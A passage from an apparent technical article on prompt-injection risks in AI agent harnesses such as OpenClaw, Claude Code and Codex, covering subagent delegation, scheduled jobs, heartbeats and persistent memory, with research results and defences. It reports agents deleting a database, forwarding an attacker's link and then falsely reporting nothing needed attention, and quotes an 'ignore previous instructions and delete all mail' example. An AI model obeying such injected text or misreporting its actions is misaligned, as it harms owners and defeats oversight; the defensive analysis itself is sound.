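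| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% | 96.2% |

Mean success after elevation was 97.3% across nine configurations. Six are in the table, and in the other three a second model reviewed actions before they ran.

The difference between the last two columns shows where the models resisted. The attack succeeded in 13 of about 41 attempts against Claude Code, but it worked every time the text reached a subagent as a user message. Almost all of Claude Code's resistance came earlier, while the main assistant was reading the text as tool output. In one test, a Claude Code subagent deleted the application's database, then warned the user and asked whether the deletion was intended.

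The 13 out of 13 scores are less alarming than they look, because the researchers allowed up to ten attempts at each objective. If each attempt has a 31.7% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The single-attempt rate applies to someone who opens a hostile project once, but the rate over repeated attempts is more relevant to a personal assistant that reads its owner's mail, since a stranger can keep sending messages.

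The 97.3% is also a mean over small samples, with only 13 to 15 elevations in each configuration. The baseline is an imperfect control because the researchers used existing techniques for it but adapted the delegation attack to Claude Code's greater caution, so some of the improvement may reflect the extra effort. The Codex comparison isolates the change of level better, but it is a single case.

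None of the six harnesses is a general personal assistant, and the researchers didn't test OpenClaw. OpenClaw also delivers tasks as user messages, so untrusted text can gain authority there in the same way. How often OpenClaw's subagents would act on a hostile task is unknown. That could depend on the models, the available tools and the wording around the task.

He and colleagues also tested text that reached the system level through a custom subagent's definition. When the definition stated the harmful action openly, the number of objectives achieved without a reviewer ranged from none on Claude Code to all 13 on OpenCode. Claude Code refused because the action was unrelated to starting the application, although it didn't call the instruction malicious. When the definition hid the harm, the attack achieved all 13 objectives on every harness, with a mean success rate of 80.3% per attempt.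 That rate applies only once the attacker has got the definition installed. Claude Code's refusals show that a model can still consider whether a system-level instruction fits the user's request, and refuse it if it doesn't.

### Goals and scheduled tasks

Text can gain authority in the same way without a subagent. Some harnesses let a model store a persistent goal, which the harness keeps sending back until the model completes or abandons it. The model can copy text from a file into a goal or scheduled task, and the harness can later present that text as a user message.

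He and colleagues repeated their tests with scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and with persistent goals in Codex. The attacks achieved all 13 objectives in all four setups. They don't report success rates per attempt for these tests, so it isn't clear whether stored tasks are as reliable for an attacker as delegation.

The delay before a scheduled job runs makes the source of its instructions harder to trace. Suppose the assistant reads an email on Monday and turns a sentence in it into a daily job. On Tuesday at 07:00, a run starts with a request that looks like the owner's, and the email is not in its context. An owner who reads only Tuesday's transcript could not tell that a stranger had suggested the job.

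### What happens to a subagent's results

OpenClaw treats the text a subagent returns to its parent more cautiously. It classes this output as a report or evidence, not as instructions from the user, and specifies that the output cannot override system, developer or user policy. When a subagent finishes, the gateway puts its latest reply into an internal message with a status and running statistics. The gateway determines the status from what happened to the run, not from the subagent's text, so a run that times out is not recorded as a success even if the reply reports that the task is finished.

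OpenClaw tightened how subagents return results to the parent between May and July 2026. According to the May documentation, OpenClaw could use cleaned-up tool output as the result if the subagent hadn't written a reply, so text from a web page could reach the parent without the subagent summarizing it. By July, tool output could no longer replace a reply. The gateway also sent the parent an instruction to verify the result before deciding whether the original task was complete.

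A harness that reliably labels a subagent's result, for example as "evidence", can keep it out of a user message and attach a status that the subagent didn't write. The label cannot guarantee that the parent model will give the text the intended weight, though training helps. Anthropic has Claude treat results from its subagents as conversational inputs, the same category as search results. The low baseline success rates of attacks in the coding tests also suggest that current models often resist commands in tool output.

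False information is harder to stop because it doesn't need to contain a command. If a subagent reports that the plumber has a new bank account, the parent may use that account for the next payment even if it follows the label and treats the report as information rather than instructions. To catch the error, the parent would have to check the claim with a source the attacker doesn't control, for example by asking the owner to phone the plumber.

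The label can also disappear at the next handover. If the parent copies the account number into a task for a second subagent, the number arrives in a user message. The second subagent would need a separate record to trace the number back to an unverified finding.

### Judging a subagent by its identity

An assistant with several subagents may receive conflicting reports and must decide which to trust. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how each subagent's displayed identity affects that decision. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator (an assistant that assigns work and combines the results) has four subagents. One has a risky goal that the orchestrator can't see, while the other three work for the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must choose a subagent to make any changes.

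Depending on the task, the harness may show which model each subagent uses, whether it is a top or cheaper model, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could falsify these labels. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were accurate and in 74.6% when they were reversed.

The effect on the orchestrator's final action was much smaller. The risky response determined the action in 18.1% of tasks with accurate family labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the paper's worked examples, the group of models behind the labels also changes, so the labels may not account for the entire difference.

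When one subagent gave a risky response and another contradicted it, the orchestrator still adopted the risky response or let the risky subagent act in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness (range 48% to 100%). This figure excludes tasks in which the orchestrator received no contradicting evidence. Those made up 73.2% of tasks when orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, and 48.8% when they had to consult all four.

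Four of the 16 combinations used OpenClaw. Even when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator requested, the orchestrator received a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks under OpenClaw, compared with 65.6% under OpenCode. This difference can't be attributed to OpenClaw alone, because the two groups used different sets of models and the results varied widely by model. Within OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 received a safer response in 61.0% of tasks and MiniMax-M2.5 in 7.0%. The results do show that an orchestrator can fail to compare answers because some of them never reach it.

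Mao and colleagues tested three defenses with MiniMax-M3 in three harnesses, using another language model to score the results:

- Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the score for harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three harnesses.
- Proving that the identities were genuine increased final harm in all three harnesses, by between 0.2 and 6.5 points on a 100-point scale.
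- Requiring a check before any change improved most measurements in OpenCode and Pi, but only two of eight in OpenClaw.

The second result is possible because proof of identity only confirms which model is answering. A genuine, well-regarded model can still be working from poisoned instructions, and the proof may make its answer more persuasive. For a personal assistant, this matters most when the owner has connected several agents or outside coding tools. Ordinary OpenClaw subagents run under their parent's identity, so an attacker has less to impersonate.

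### Carrying provenance across the handover

*When Context Gets Root* tests no remedies and reports no vendor responses, but Anthropic had already described the underlying problem in March 2026 in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A parent agent's instruction becomes the user message inside a subagent, which makes the task look fully authorized. Auto mode uses a second model to review actions in place of the user. This model checks a task before the subagent starts, while it is still clear that the task came from the assistant and not the user.

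The reviewer also checks the subagent's actions as it works and its full history when it finishes. If the final check finds a problem, Claude Code still passes the result to the parent, with a warning attached. This avoids throwing away useful work after a false alarm, but the warning can't undo anything the subagent has already done.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the check before a subagent starts requires Claude Code 2.1.178 or later, although the March article already describes it. He et al. tested version 2.1.210 and found that automatic reviewers in Claude Code and two other harnesses could still mistake an elevated task for a request the user had approved. Since version 2.1.222, Claude Code's reviewer has also checked messages between agents.

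The reviewer sees the user's messages and most tool calls, but not tool results. Anthropic removes the results so that hostile text in them can't manipulate the reviewer, and accepts that this also removes information about where text came from. In the boiler example, the reviewer could judge whether comparing prices fits the owner's request, but it couldn't tell that the warranty condition came from the plumber.

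Nobody could work that out from the task's wording either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise argues that once a stored memory has lost the record of its source and permitted use, nobody can tell from its text alone how much authority it should have. A harness therefore has to record the source before the parent rewrites the text, and keep that record attached during the handover.

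*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this within a message. The harness marks individual passages with privilege numbers instead of giving the whole message one level, and the model has a general rule for resolving conflicts between passages. In the same task, the owner's request to compare prices could have a high number and the plumber's warranty condition a low one. The subagent could then use the condition without mistaking it for the owner's decision.

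This would solve the problem of having only three levels, but something must still determine which parts of a rewritten task came from which source. If the parent model decides, an attacker may influence the decision. The subagent must also follow the numbers. If it doesn't, only permissions enforced outside the model can stop the action.

Other proposals keep a record of the authority behind a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns of "authority drift", in which the permission that reaches a tool is broader, less traceable or longer-lasting than the one originally granted. It recommends that a delegation specify the resources, operations, purpose and time it covers, and whether the recipient may delegate further. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires cryptographic proof that the authority at every step traces back to a human's permission.

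With such a record, a tool could reject a subagent's attempt to make a payment when the owner had authorized only research. But the tool would not detect the warranty condition. The owner authorized the assistant to compare prices, and the assistant passed that job to the subagent, so every signature would be valid even though the plumber had chosen which boilers to compare. Information-flow defenses aim to catch this by tracking the text as well as the permission.

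## Scheduled jobs and outside triggers: what starts them and what they may do

A subagent usually works while its owner waits for an answer, but a scheduled job may first run hours after the owner asked for it, and can then run every day for years. The owner agrees to it once, after reading a sentence or two about what it will do. When it runs, the model reads material that didn't exist when the owner agreed, and the owner may be asleep. The harness therefore has to set the job's permissions in advance.

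### How OpenClaw creates, stores and starts a job

OpenClaw has called its scheduled jobs "automations" since version 2026.8.1, though the older cron commands still work. An owner can create one from the command line, in the dashboard or by asking the assistant in chat. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, if someone asks for much the same work several times, the model also offers to schedule it and restates the plan in plain words, such as a summary of overnight updates every weekday at 07:00. If the user agrees, the model creates the job, immediately runs it once as a test, and removes it if the test fails.

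According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, a person can use the assistant to change any job on the gateway only if they are an administrator logged in to the dashboard or a chat sender whom the configuration lists by name as an owner. An earlier version of the page excluded chat channels altogether. The gateway issues a single-use permit for each change, which expires after 60 seconds, and it doesn't issue one in response to a subagent's report. These checks establish who started the turn, but not what led the model to request the change. If the owner asks about the plumber and the model opens a hostile email in the same turn, the email could influence a request made with the owner's authority over every job.

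OpenClaw keeps jobs in a database, so they survive a restart. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, earlier versions used a text file, `jobs.json`. A model with file-editing tools can no longer change a job by rewriting that file, but one with an unrestricted command line on the gateway's machine can probably still access the database.

OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five things that can start a job: a set time, a fixed interval, a calendar rule such as every weekday at 07:00, the end of a watched command, and new output from a command that keeps running. An owner can also attach a condition, a small script that the scheduler runs as often as every 30 seconds to check whether the job should start. A separate feature, the heartbeat, wakes the assistant every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist.

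Some of these mechanisms add outside text to the job's prompt. When a command's output starts a run, the scheduler appends that output to the job's instructions, and does the same with any message from a condition script. If a job watches for new comments on the owner's website, anyone who can comment may be able to write part of the prompt.

### Which conversation a job can read

Most jobs are agent turns, in which the model receives a stored prompt and can call tools. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes four kinds of session for them:

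| Session | What the run can read | When OpenClaw uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Main | The agent's main conversation | Default for reminders and heartbeats |
| Current | A limited, recent part of the conversation in which someone created the job | Default for agent turns created in a conversation |
| Isolated | No earlier conversation | Default for agent turns created without a conversation, such as from the command line |
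| Custom | The history of earlier runs in the same named session | Only if the creator chooses it |

The same briefing starts with different context depending on how the owner set it up. If the owner asked for it on WhatsApp, the run can read recent messages from that chat, but if the owner typed a command, it starts without earlier context. A custom session suits a report that builds on yesterday's, but it also brings back any hostile text that yesterday's run read.

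The choice of session doesn't limit what the run can do. An isolated run can still use every tool the job's permissions allow and open the same mailbox and files as any other run.

### Jobs that run without a model turn

Two kinds of job run without starting an agent turn. A command job runs a fixed program on the gateway's machine and sends its output wherever the owner chose. A script job runs a short JavaScript program that can call the agent's tools. Instructions in a stranger's email can't redirect either kind, because no model reads the email and decides what to do next. Using one of these jobs for a routine check, such as whether a backup finished, removes the risk of prompt injection from the job itself.

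Command jobs also run outside the approval prompts and tool lists that apply to agents. Only an administrator can create one, and OpenClaw runs it as part of the gateway. Skipping those checks is reasonable as long as the administrator controls what runs. But many command jobs will call a helper script, and if that script is in a folder the assistant can edit, a manipulated agent turn could change it. The next scheduled run would then execute the altered script with no further check. Owners should keep such scripts where the assistant can't write.

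A script job can also bring a model back in by putting its result into the main session and requesting an immediate heartbeat, so that the assistant reacts to the result. If the script copied subject lines from new emails into that result, the model will read text written by strangers.

### Permissions when the owner is absent

In OpenClaw, a job's tool permissions depend on who created it. If the model did, the job gets at most the tools available in the turn that created it, and the model can't add tools later. If an authenticated operator created the job without naming any tools, OpenClaw stores an asterisk as its tool list, which means the job has no tool restriction of its own. OpenClaw introduced these explicit lists in version 2026.8.1, and older jobs without one behave as before until someone edits their tool permissions or recreates them.

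The cap applies attenuation over time, since tomorrow's run can't have more tools than today's conversation had. It stops a restricted guest from getting more access by scheduling a job. It limits the owner much less, because the owner's own turns normally have nearly every tool. A briefing the owner requests in chat can therefore send messages and run commands, although it only needs to read mail. A briefing the owner creates from the command line has no cap at all. OpenClaw bases the limit on how far it trusts the job's creator, but the danger in a briefing comes from what the job will read.

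A model that can run any command on the gateway's machine might also get around the cap by creating a job with OpenClaw's own command-line program. Unless OpenClaw can tell that the model, not the operator, ran the program, it would treat the job as the operator's.

Jobs that use apps connected through Codex have a stricter rule. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes say that the permissions captured when a job is created set an upper limit, and that the gateway checks them against current accounts and policy before every run. If the owner has since revoked an app, the run fails instead of falling back on other credentials. Tools that need someone present to approve them are unavailable. A subagent that keeps its requester's old permissions after the owner has changed them has no such protection.

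OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default, so an owner who wants to approve individual commands has to turn approvals on. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a scheduled run that needs permission then sends a request to the dashboard or the owner's phone or desktop app, and waits. If none of these is connected, OpenClaw denies the request immediately.

If the owner answers "always allow", OpenClaw creates a standing grant for one exact command in one job, run in the same folder with the same environment settings. If any of these differs by a single byte, the grant no longer matches. A substantive edit to the job cancels the grant, even if someone later restores the original wording, but pausing and resuming the job does not. Commands that run a file whose contents can change still need approval each time. Grants have no expiry date by default, but the owner can set one. OpenClaw's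 *Approvals* describes a list showing each grant's command and how often the job has used it.

This permission is limited, so a manipulated run can't use approval for a mail search to delete a folder. But the approval doesn't cover what the search returns. Each morning it returns different emails, written after the owner approved the command.

Approval also depends on checking who gave it, and OpenClaw has had two flaws in that check. Before version 2026.2.2, a client without approval rights could approve a waiting command by sending a chat message, according to *CVE-2026-28473* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. An OSV entry describes a similar flaw, fixed in version 2026.3.28, that let Discord users who could send commands approve them without being on the list of approvers. OpenClaw no longer shows approval requests from scheduled jobs in chat channels, although its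 stated reason is to avoid repeating the same request on every run.

### Where the result goes and what the owner sees

OpenClaw's *Automation delivery* lists three options for a job's result: announce it in a chat, post it to a web address, or send nothing. When the scheduler announces a result, it usually also adds the text to that chat's history so the assistant can answer follow-up questions. So even when a job runs in isolation from the old conversation, its output still enters that conversation, including any false information the job picked up from a stranger's email.

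Setting a job to send nothing only stops the scheduler from delivering the final reply. The model can still use the messaging tool during the run if a chat route is available, so an owner who wants the job to stay silent has to remove that tool.

A run can also end without a message when there is nothing to report. OpenClaw and Hermes both use a special reply for this, and Nous Research recommends it in Hermes for a job that checks a web page every hour, which would otherwise send the owner 24 messages a day. But a manipulated run can use the same reply after doing something harmful, and the owner would then have to open the run history to find out. OpenClaw keeps that history for seven days but by default removes an isolated run's session after 24 hours. An owner who notices a strange sent email on Thursday may therefore be able to confirm that Monday's job ran, but not see what the model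 read.

OpenClaw's alerts cover technical failures. It sends an alert after two failed runs in a row if the job has somewhere to send it, and it turns off a recurring job after ten. A run counts as successful if the model finishes normally, even if it replies that it couldn't do the task.

A job's failure can start another run. When a job created in a conversation fails, OpenClaw by default sends that conversation a repair request instead of the first failure alert in chat. The assistant handles the request with the conversation's usual tools and may, for example, fix an instructions file that the job uses. OpenClaw marks the job's name, prompt and last error as untrusted, and withholds the owner's identity so that the repair run can't change the job itself. These precautions are sensible because an outsider may have written part of the error message.

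### The 07:00 briefing under these rules

Suppose the owner creates the briefing from the command line, with only a schedule, a prompt and a chat to send it to. At 07:00 the gateway opens an isolated session with no tool restriction for the job. The model searches the overnight mail and finds a message containing instructions for the assistant to forward recent invoices to an unfamiliar address. The owner gets an ordinary briefing, perhaps with a warning, if the model ignores the instructions. If it follows them, the mail tool sends the invoices without anyone's approval, and the scheduler records the job as successful.

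The owner can prevent this by limiting the job to a list of the tools it needs. The briefing job has to search and read mail, but not send anything, because the scheduler delivers the final reply. If the job has only reading tools, an attempt to forward the invoices fails whatever the model decides. The email can still distort the briefing, but it can't by itself cause the job to send the mailbox's contents to whoever wrote it.

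This works only if the assistant has separate tools for reading and sending. Some assistants read mail through a command-line program, and a tool list that includes the command line allows almost anything. In that case, the owner can turn on approvals and give standing approval to the exact search command. The search then runs every morning without a prompt, while any other command waits for an answer or fails.

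### Runs that a stranger can start

With an inbound trigger, the stranger's message also starts the run. OpenClaw can start runs from web requests sent by other services. The feature is off by default, and according to OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks*, every request must include a secret token. The token proves that the request came from a service the owner connected, but not who wrote the text. When a stranger sends an email, the program watching the inbox forwards the message with a valid token.

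These requests come in two main forms. A wake request puts a notice into the assistant's main session, and OpenClaw doesn't mark the text as untrusted. An agent request starts a separate run, normally in a fresh session, and OpenClaw wraps the text in its warnings about external content. OpenClaw's guidance is that owners should use wake requests only for short notices they control. An owner who forwards raw email in a wake request would put strangers' text into the main session without marking it as untrusted.

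OpenClaw itself made this mistake when it was still called Clawdbot, by passing the body of an incoming email to the model as a trusted prompt. The description of the fix in OpenClaw's code history gives the example of an email telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and delete all mail.

OpenClaw also gives runs started by outside requests different instructions from trusted scheduled jobs. It tells the model in every isolated scheduled run, and in every agent run started by an outside request, that nobody is there to clarify or approve anything and that the final reply must be the finished result. A trusted scheduled job's own prompt can override these rules by deliberately asking for a plan or a question, and the run may delete the job once nobody needs it. Neither exception applies to a run started from outside, because a stranger's email might otherwise pass for the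 job's own prompt and override the general rules.

These instructions affect how the model behaves but don't take away any tools. They also discourage the model from asking the owner about a suspicious message, even though asking would often be the safest response. The model can still refuse and say so in its reply.

For Gmail, the tools a run can use depend on how the owner has routed the mail. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* warns that without custom routing, new mail starts a run as the owner's default agent, and recommends a restricted reader agent instead. OpenClaw's newer watcher for other mailboxes has safer defaults. It accepts mail only from listed senders it can authenticate, starts a restricted reader, and cannot send or change mail. This shuts out most strangers, but if the plumber is on the list, an attacker who has taken over the plumber's real account would still get through.

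The 07:00 briefing reads the same inbox as a Gmail trigger, but OpenClaw treats the briefing as a trusted job because the owner wrote its prompt. An owner might build a restricted reader for new mail but leave the briefing with access to every tool. An attack emailed by a stranger could then fail against the reader and still succeed when the briefing runs.

### Whether a new job should start enabled

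When the model creates a job that the user has agreed to, OpenClaw enables it immediately and calls this a deliberate safety choice. It argues that the scheduler supervises only enabled jobs. If an enabled job keeps failing, the owner is notified and the scheduler eventually disables it. A job that stays disabled because its approval never arrives doesn't run or appear in the default list, and the owner gets no explanation. OpenClaw also notes that the user confirms the job before the model creates it and sees real output from the immediate test.

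This is a convincing argument about reliability, because a reminder to take medicine shouldn't wait unnoticed for a click. But the supervision catches jobs that fail, so it could miss an attacker's job that runs without errors every day.

The confirmation is also weak protection against prompt injection. It depends on the model following OpenClaw's instructions to request it, so a model that mistakes a stranger's request for the owner's may skip it. The scheduled-task attacks by He and colleagues relied on a similar mistake in other harnesses, and a job that starts enabled leaves an OpenClaw owner little time to catch it. The test run makes this worse because it uses real tools and sends real messages. It is a useful preview of an honest job, but a hostile job carries out its first attack during the test.

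OpenClaw objects to disabled jobs that nobody can see, but a better design could avoid that problem. New jobs could wait in a visible list, trigger a reminder to the owner, and expire after a day if unanswered. OpenClaw already sends command approvals to the dashboard and apps, and could send new jobs there too. The request should show the stored prompt, schedule and tools, because the model writes the summary in the chat and might leave something out. A computer science lecture at UT Austin recommends the same principle, that a person should approve the exact action the system has prepared. It gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's live data during a code freeze, when the only safeguard was an instruction the model could ignore.

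Owners would have to click once more for each job the model creates. That is far less tiring than approving every command, so they are more likely to read what they approve. The check wouldn't catch everything. An owner might well accept a daily price comparison limited to boilers with a ten-year warranty, without realizing that the plumber had suggested the limit. Still, for jobs created by the model, the security case for waiting for approval is stronger than OpenClaw's case against it. Jobs that the owner creates directly don't need a second approval.

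### Scheduled tasks in Claude Code and Codex

Other products handle it differently when a job needs permission and nobody is there to give it. Anthropic offers three kinds of scheduling in Claude Code, and OpenAI applies the user's usual sandbox settings to scheduled work in Codex.

| Product | Approval during a run | What the job can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud | No permission mode to choose | Selected repositories and connectors, but no local files |
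| Claude Code, desktop | Configurable for each task | Local files, configured MCP servers and connectors |
| Claude Code, `/loop` | Same as the open session | Local files and the session's MCP servers |
| Codex | Actions outside the sandbox fail, apart from commands the user has allowed | Whatever the default sandbox permits |

Anthropic once ruled out approval prompts during runs of Claude Code's cloud tasks. Its newer documentation still describes the tasks as autonomous but also covers cases in which a run stops and waits for the user. The main protection is the choice of what to connect, such as whether a task gets a mail connector. A task also works on a fresh copy of the code instead of the owner's own files.

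Desktop tasks can reach more, but the owner can also see more of what they have done. According to the independent guide claudefa.st, users can view every past run, including skipped ones, and revoke saved tool approvals. The guide also explains that each task's prompt is in an ordinary file on the computer and that edits take effect at the next run. Any program or assistant that can write to the file can therefore change the job.

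According to OpenAI's *Automations*, a scheduled Codex run in a read-only sandbox can't change files, use the network or operate other apps. In a sandbox that allows writing, it can change files in its own workspace but still can't use the network or operate other apps. A briefing that fetches mail with a command would therefore fail until the user added a rule allowing that command. OpenAI warns that the risk is higher if the user has given Codex full access.

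According to OpenClaw's *Codex approval and sandbox modes*, OpenClaw defaults to full access with approvals off when it runs Codex locally as an agent's engine. It turns approvals off so that heartbeats and other unattended runs don't stop at a prompt nobody can answer. If the computer's Codex requirements forbid this, OpenClaw switches to a mode with reviewed permissions. An owner who knows Codex's own sandbox settings might wrongly expect the same limits under OpenClaw.

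OpenClaw is trying to avoid a real problem. In *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, jld, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, complained that a scheduled task had spent the night waiting for permission to use MCP tools. But a harness can avoid the wait without granting full access. If it refuses only the action that needs permission, as Codex does, the model can often finish the rest of the briefing and report what it couldn't do.

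## How an injected instruction survives in memory and recurring tasks

A hostile email may mislead only one scheduled run, but if the model also saves the instruction, later runs can repeat the harm without another email. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an assistant running GLM-5 that was sorting an inbox when it opened a message that appeared to come from a colleague. The message claimed that a tracker link had gone missing from the assistant's list of recurring tasks and asked for the entry to be restored. GLM-5 added it. At the next scheduled check, in a new session, it read the list, sent another colleague a status report containing the attacker's link, and replied that nothing needed attention. The email was no longer in its context, and the entry in its own task file didn't show who had suggested it.

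### Writing, reloading and acting

An attack like this has to get through three stages. The model writes the text somewhere that outlasts the conversation, such as a memory file, a task list or a job's prompt. A later run reloads that text, and the model then acts on it. The overall success rate is

P(success) = P(write) × P(reload | write) × P(act | write and reload),

where the bar means "given that". Suppose 100 hostile emails lead to 20 written instructions, later runs reload 18 of them, and the model acts on 9. The three rates are 20%, 90% and 50%, and their product is 9%. Each rate counts only the cases that got through the stage before, so the formula holds even if the stages influence each other. They often do. For example, a model that records a suspicious address as a warning is less likely to send anything to it later.

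A recurring task also multiplies the harm from each successful injection. OpenClaw's default background check runs every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. If one hostile email in ten gets into the check's instructions, and every check then acts on it, hostile emails cause an average of 4.8 harmful actions each in the first day. A success rate for a single conversation would be 10% and would not count the repeated actions.

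### How often stored instructions take effect

Xu and colleagues tested five models on Nanobot, a small open-source assistant that resembles OpenClaw, with everyday jobs such as banking, shopping and booking travel. The attacker could plant text once, in something the assistant would read, and had no further contact with the assistant. Of the 101 attack tasks, 35 were meant to cause immediate harm, 36 targeted the memory file and 30 targeted a list of recurring tasks.

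Nanobot adds the memory file to the system prompt of every new session. For recurring tasks, its heartbeat prompts the model to open HEARTBEAT.md and carry out the tasks in it. After each successful write, the researchers ran five new sessions and recorded whether the model acted on the instruction in any of them. They counted reloading the instruction and acting on it as one stage.

| Model | Heartbeat: written (of 30) | Heartbeat: acted on | Memory: written (of 36) | Memory: acted on |
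|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 25 | 24 | 19 |

Qwen wrote the injected instruction to its memory file in 24 of 36 cases and later acted on it in 19 of those 24, or 53% of all cases. Across all five models, the assistant acted on 58 of the 62 instructions saved as heartbeat tasks and 48 of the 61 saved in memory. The models differed mainly in how often they saved the instruction, although GPT-5.4's perfect rate of acting on it is based on only four cases.

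According to the paper, the extra stage generally makes these attacks less successful than immediate ones. That was true for GPT-5.4, but Qwen carried out 83% of the heartbeat attacks compared with 57% of the immediate ones, and GLM-5 was also more vulnerable to heartbeat attacks.

Nanobot's wording probably made models more likely to act on planted entries. Nanobot introduces the memory file with an instruction to apply saved preferences automatically, without confirmation, and its heartbeat prompt includes a similar instruction for tasks. A model that obeyed a planted entry was therefore following Nanobot's instructions. A harness that presented memory as notes to check might produce different results.

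The instructions lost little of their effect over the five sessions. Qwen acted on 23 heartbeat tasks in each of the first four sessions and 21 in the fifth. This is unsurprising, since every session started fresh and loaded the same file. Five sessions in quick succession can't show what would happen over months in which the assistant keeps editing that file.

Unlike heartbeat tasks, which need no request, memory entries depended heavily on what the user asked next. A follow-up with GLM-5 and Qwen tested 34 planted entries with four later requests each. The models acted on 20 entries when the user repeated the original request, 20 when the user reworded it, and none when the user asked for something different, even in the same area of work. The main test always used a request suited to the planted entry, so its memory rates are close to a worst case.

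GLM-5 often checked with the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address, which helps explain why it acted on only four of nine memory entries. No user was available during a heartbeat, and it acted on all 12 tasks.

### Warnings and labels

Xu and colleagues tried three defenses on Qwen, GLM-5 and Claude. The first added safety principles to the system prompt, including a rule that lasting changes need an explicit request from the user. It stopped every persistent attack on Claude and all but one on GLM-5, almost entirely by preventing writes. But Claude's score on legitimate work fell from 88% to 79%, and successful memory attacks on Qwen rose from 19 to 26.

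The second defense told the models that they could edit or delete suspicious entries, but none of them did so in any later session. The prompt also told them to normally follow the files' contents, so it only weakly encouraged them to review the entries.

For the third, the harness labeled stored text as untrusted whenever it showed the text to the model. Successful attacks fell from 44 to 32 of 66 on Qwen, from 16 to 8 on GLM-5 and from 11 to 2 on Claude. Again the models wrote down fewer instructions but acted on most of the ones they wrote. The label probably doesn't explain the drop in writes, because both files started out empty and the harness didn't label empty files. Some of the improvement may be variation between runs.

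The researchers also ran the memory attacks on Hermes, where the success rate fell from 53% to 28% for Qwen and from 22% to 6% for Claude. Hermes's scanner for suspicious memory text matched none of the 89 attack files, and the researchers attribute the drop to the models' own caution.

### Background reading without a hostile command

Stored text can do harm without containing an instruction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5. In that version, background heartbeats ran by default in the same session as the owner's chat, so anything the assistant read during a heartbeat could still be in its context when the owner next asked a question, even if the owner had never seen it.

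The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and posted false advice there. Some posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, others promoted the riskier of two fictional financial services, and the rest cited academic papers that don't exist. The assistant read a post during a heartbeat and then answered a related question in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the assistant followed the advice in 47% of cases, averaged over five configured personalities. The rate was 61% for the boldest and 17% for the most skeptical. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and an attacker can fake agreement with a few extra accounts.

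To test long-term memory, the researchers had the user ask the assistant to save what it had learned, without mentioning the false advice, and then started a new session.

| User's request to save | Advice saved | Later answer followed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 27% | 18% |
| Explicit request to review the session and update memory | 91% | 76% |
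| Same explicit request, with the false post among 19 harmless ones | 29% | 18% |

Each row covers 45 runs. With the explicit request, the assistant saved the advice in 41 runs and followed it in 34 (76%), so it acted on about 83% of what it had saved. Diluting the feed reduced saving much more than it reduced acting. Access to web search lowered the 76% to 42%, but the assistant didn't always search, and sometimes it still trusted the post after searching.

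Zhang and colleagues propose running heartbeats in a separate session but didn't test this. A separate session should block the route they measured, because if the owner asked the assistant to save what happened in their chat, that would no longer include what it had read in the background. A background run could still write to memory itself or announce a false finding in the chat.

### How OpenClaw's heartbeat has changed

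On 14 March 2026, OpenClaw added an option for isolated heartbeats, which run without the old conversation (Zhang, 2026, *Heartbeat*). The stated benefit was lower cost, since each run used about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of 100,000. The option was still off by default in October. According to that month's *Heartbeat*, the standard prompt told the model not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats. But if a background run recorded a meaningful result without notifying the owner, OpenClaw added that result to the context of the owner's next turn.

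By late November, OpenClaw had turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the running system no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md, so adding a task to that file has no effect. New installations get a job called "Proactive check", which by default still uses the agent's main conversation, the shared session that Zhang and colleagues criticized.

Each job can also keep a private note, called scratch, which replaces the old file. OpenClaw includes the note in the context of that job's runs. The model can update the note during a run but can't use this access to change other jobs. If the model can update the note for the owner's 07:00 briefing, a hostile email on Monday could lead it to add a line that Tuesday's briefing would reload, even if every briefing ran in an isolated session.

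An injected instruction can also survive the upgrade. OpenClaw's repair program imports supported contents of HEARTBEAT.md into the new jobs, and the described process includes no check on who suggested each task. Owners should read the converted jobs after upgrading, especially if the assistant had been reading mail from strangers.

### Storing an instruction and obeying it later

A model can keep a hostile instruction for a long time without acting on it, so a test in which it does nothing harmful is hard to interpret. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first session, the user asked the assistant to look up compliance rules and save any it found. One document contained a rule to copy outgoing email to an attacker's address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the assistant to review its saved policies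 and draft a project update. Because the user had asked the assistant to save rules, the rates at which models saved the hostile rule don't measure how often they would save one without being asked.

Three models often kept the address but never sent anything to it. Leong then supplied the content for the update and asked them to send it as well as draft it.

| Model | Address in memory | Sent to attacker after a request to draft | Sent to attacker after a request to send |
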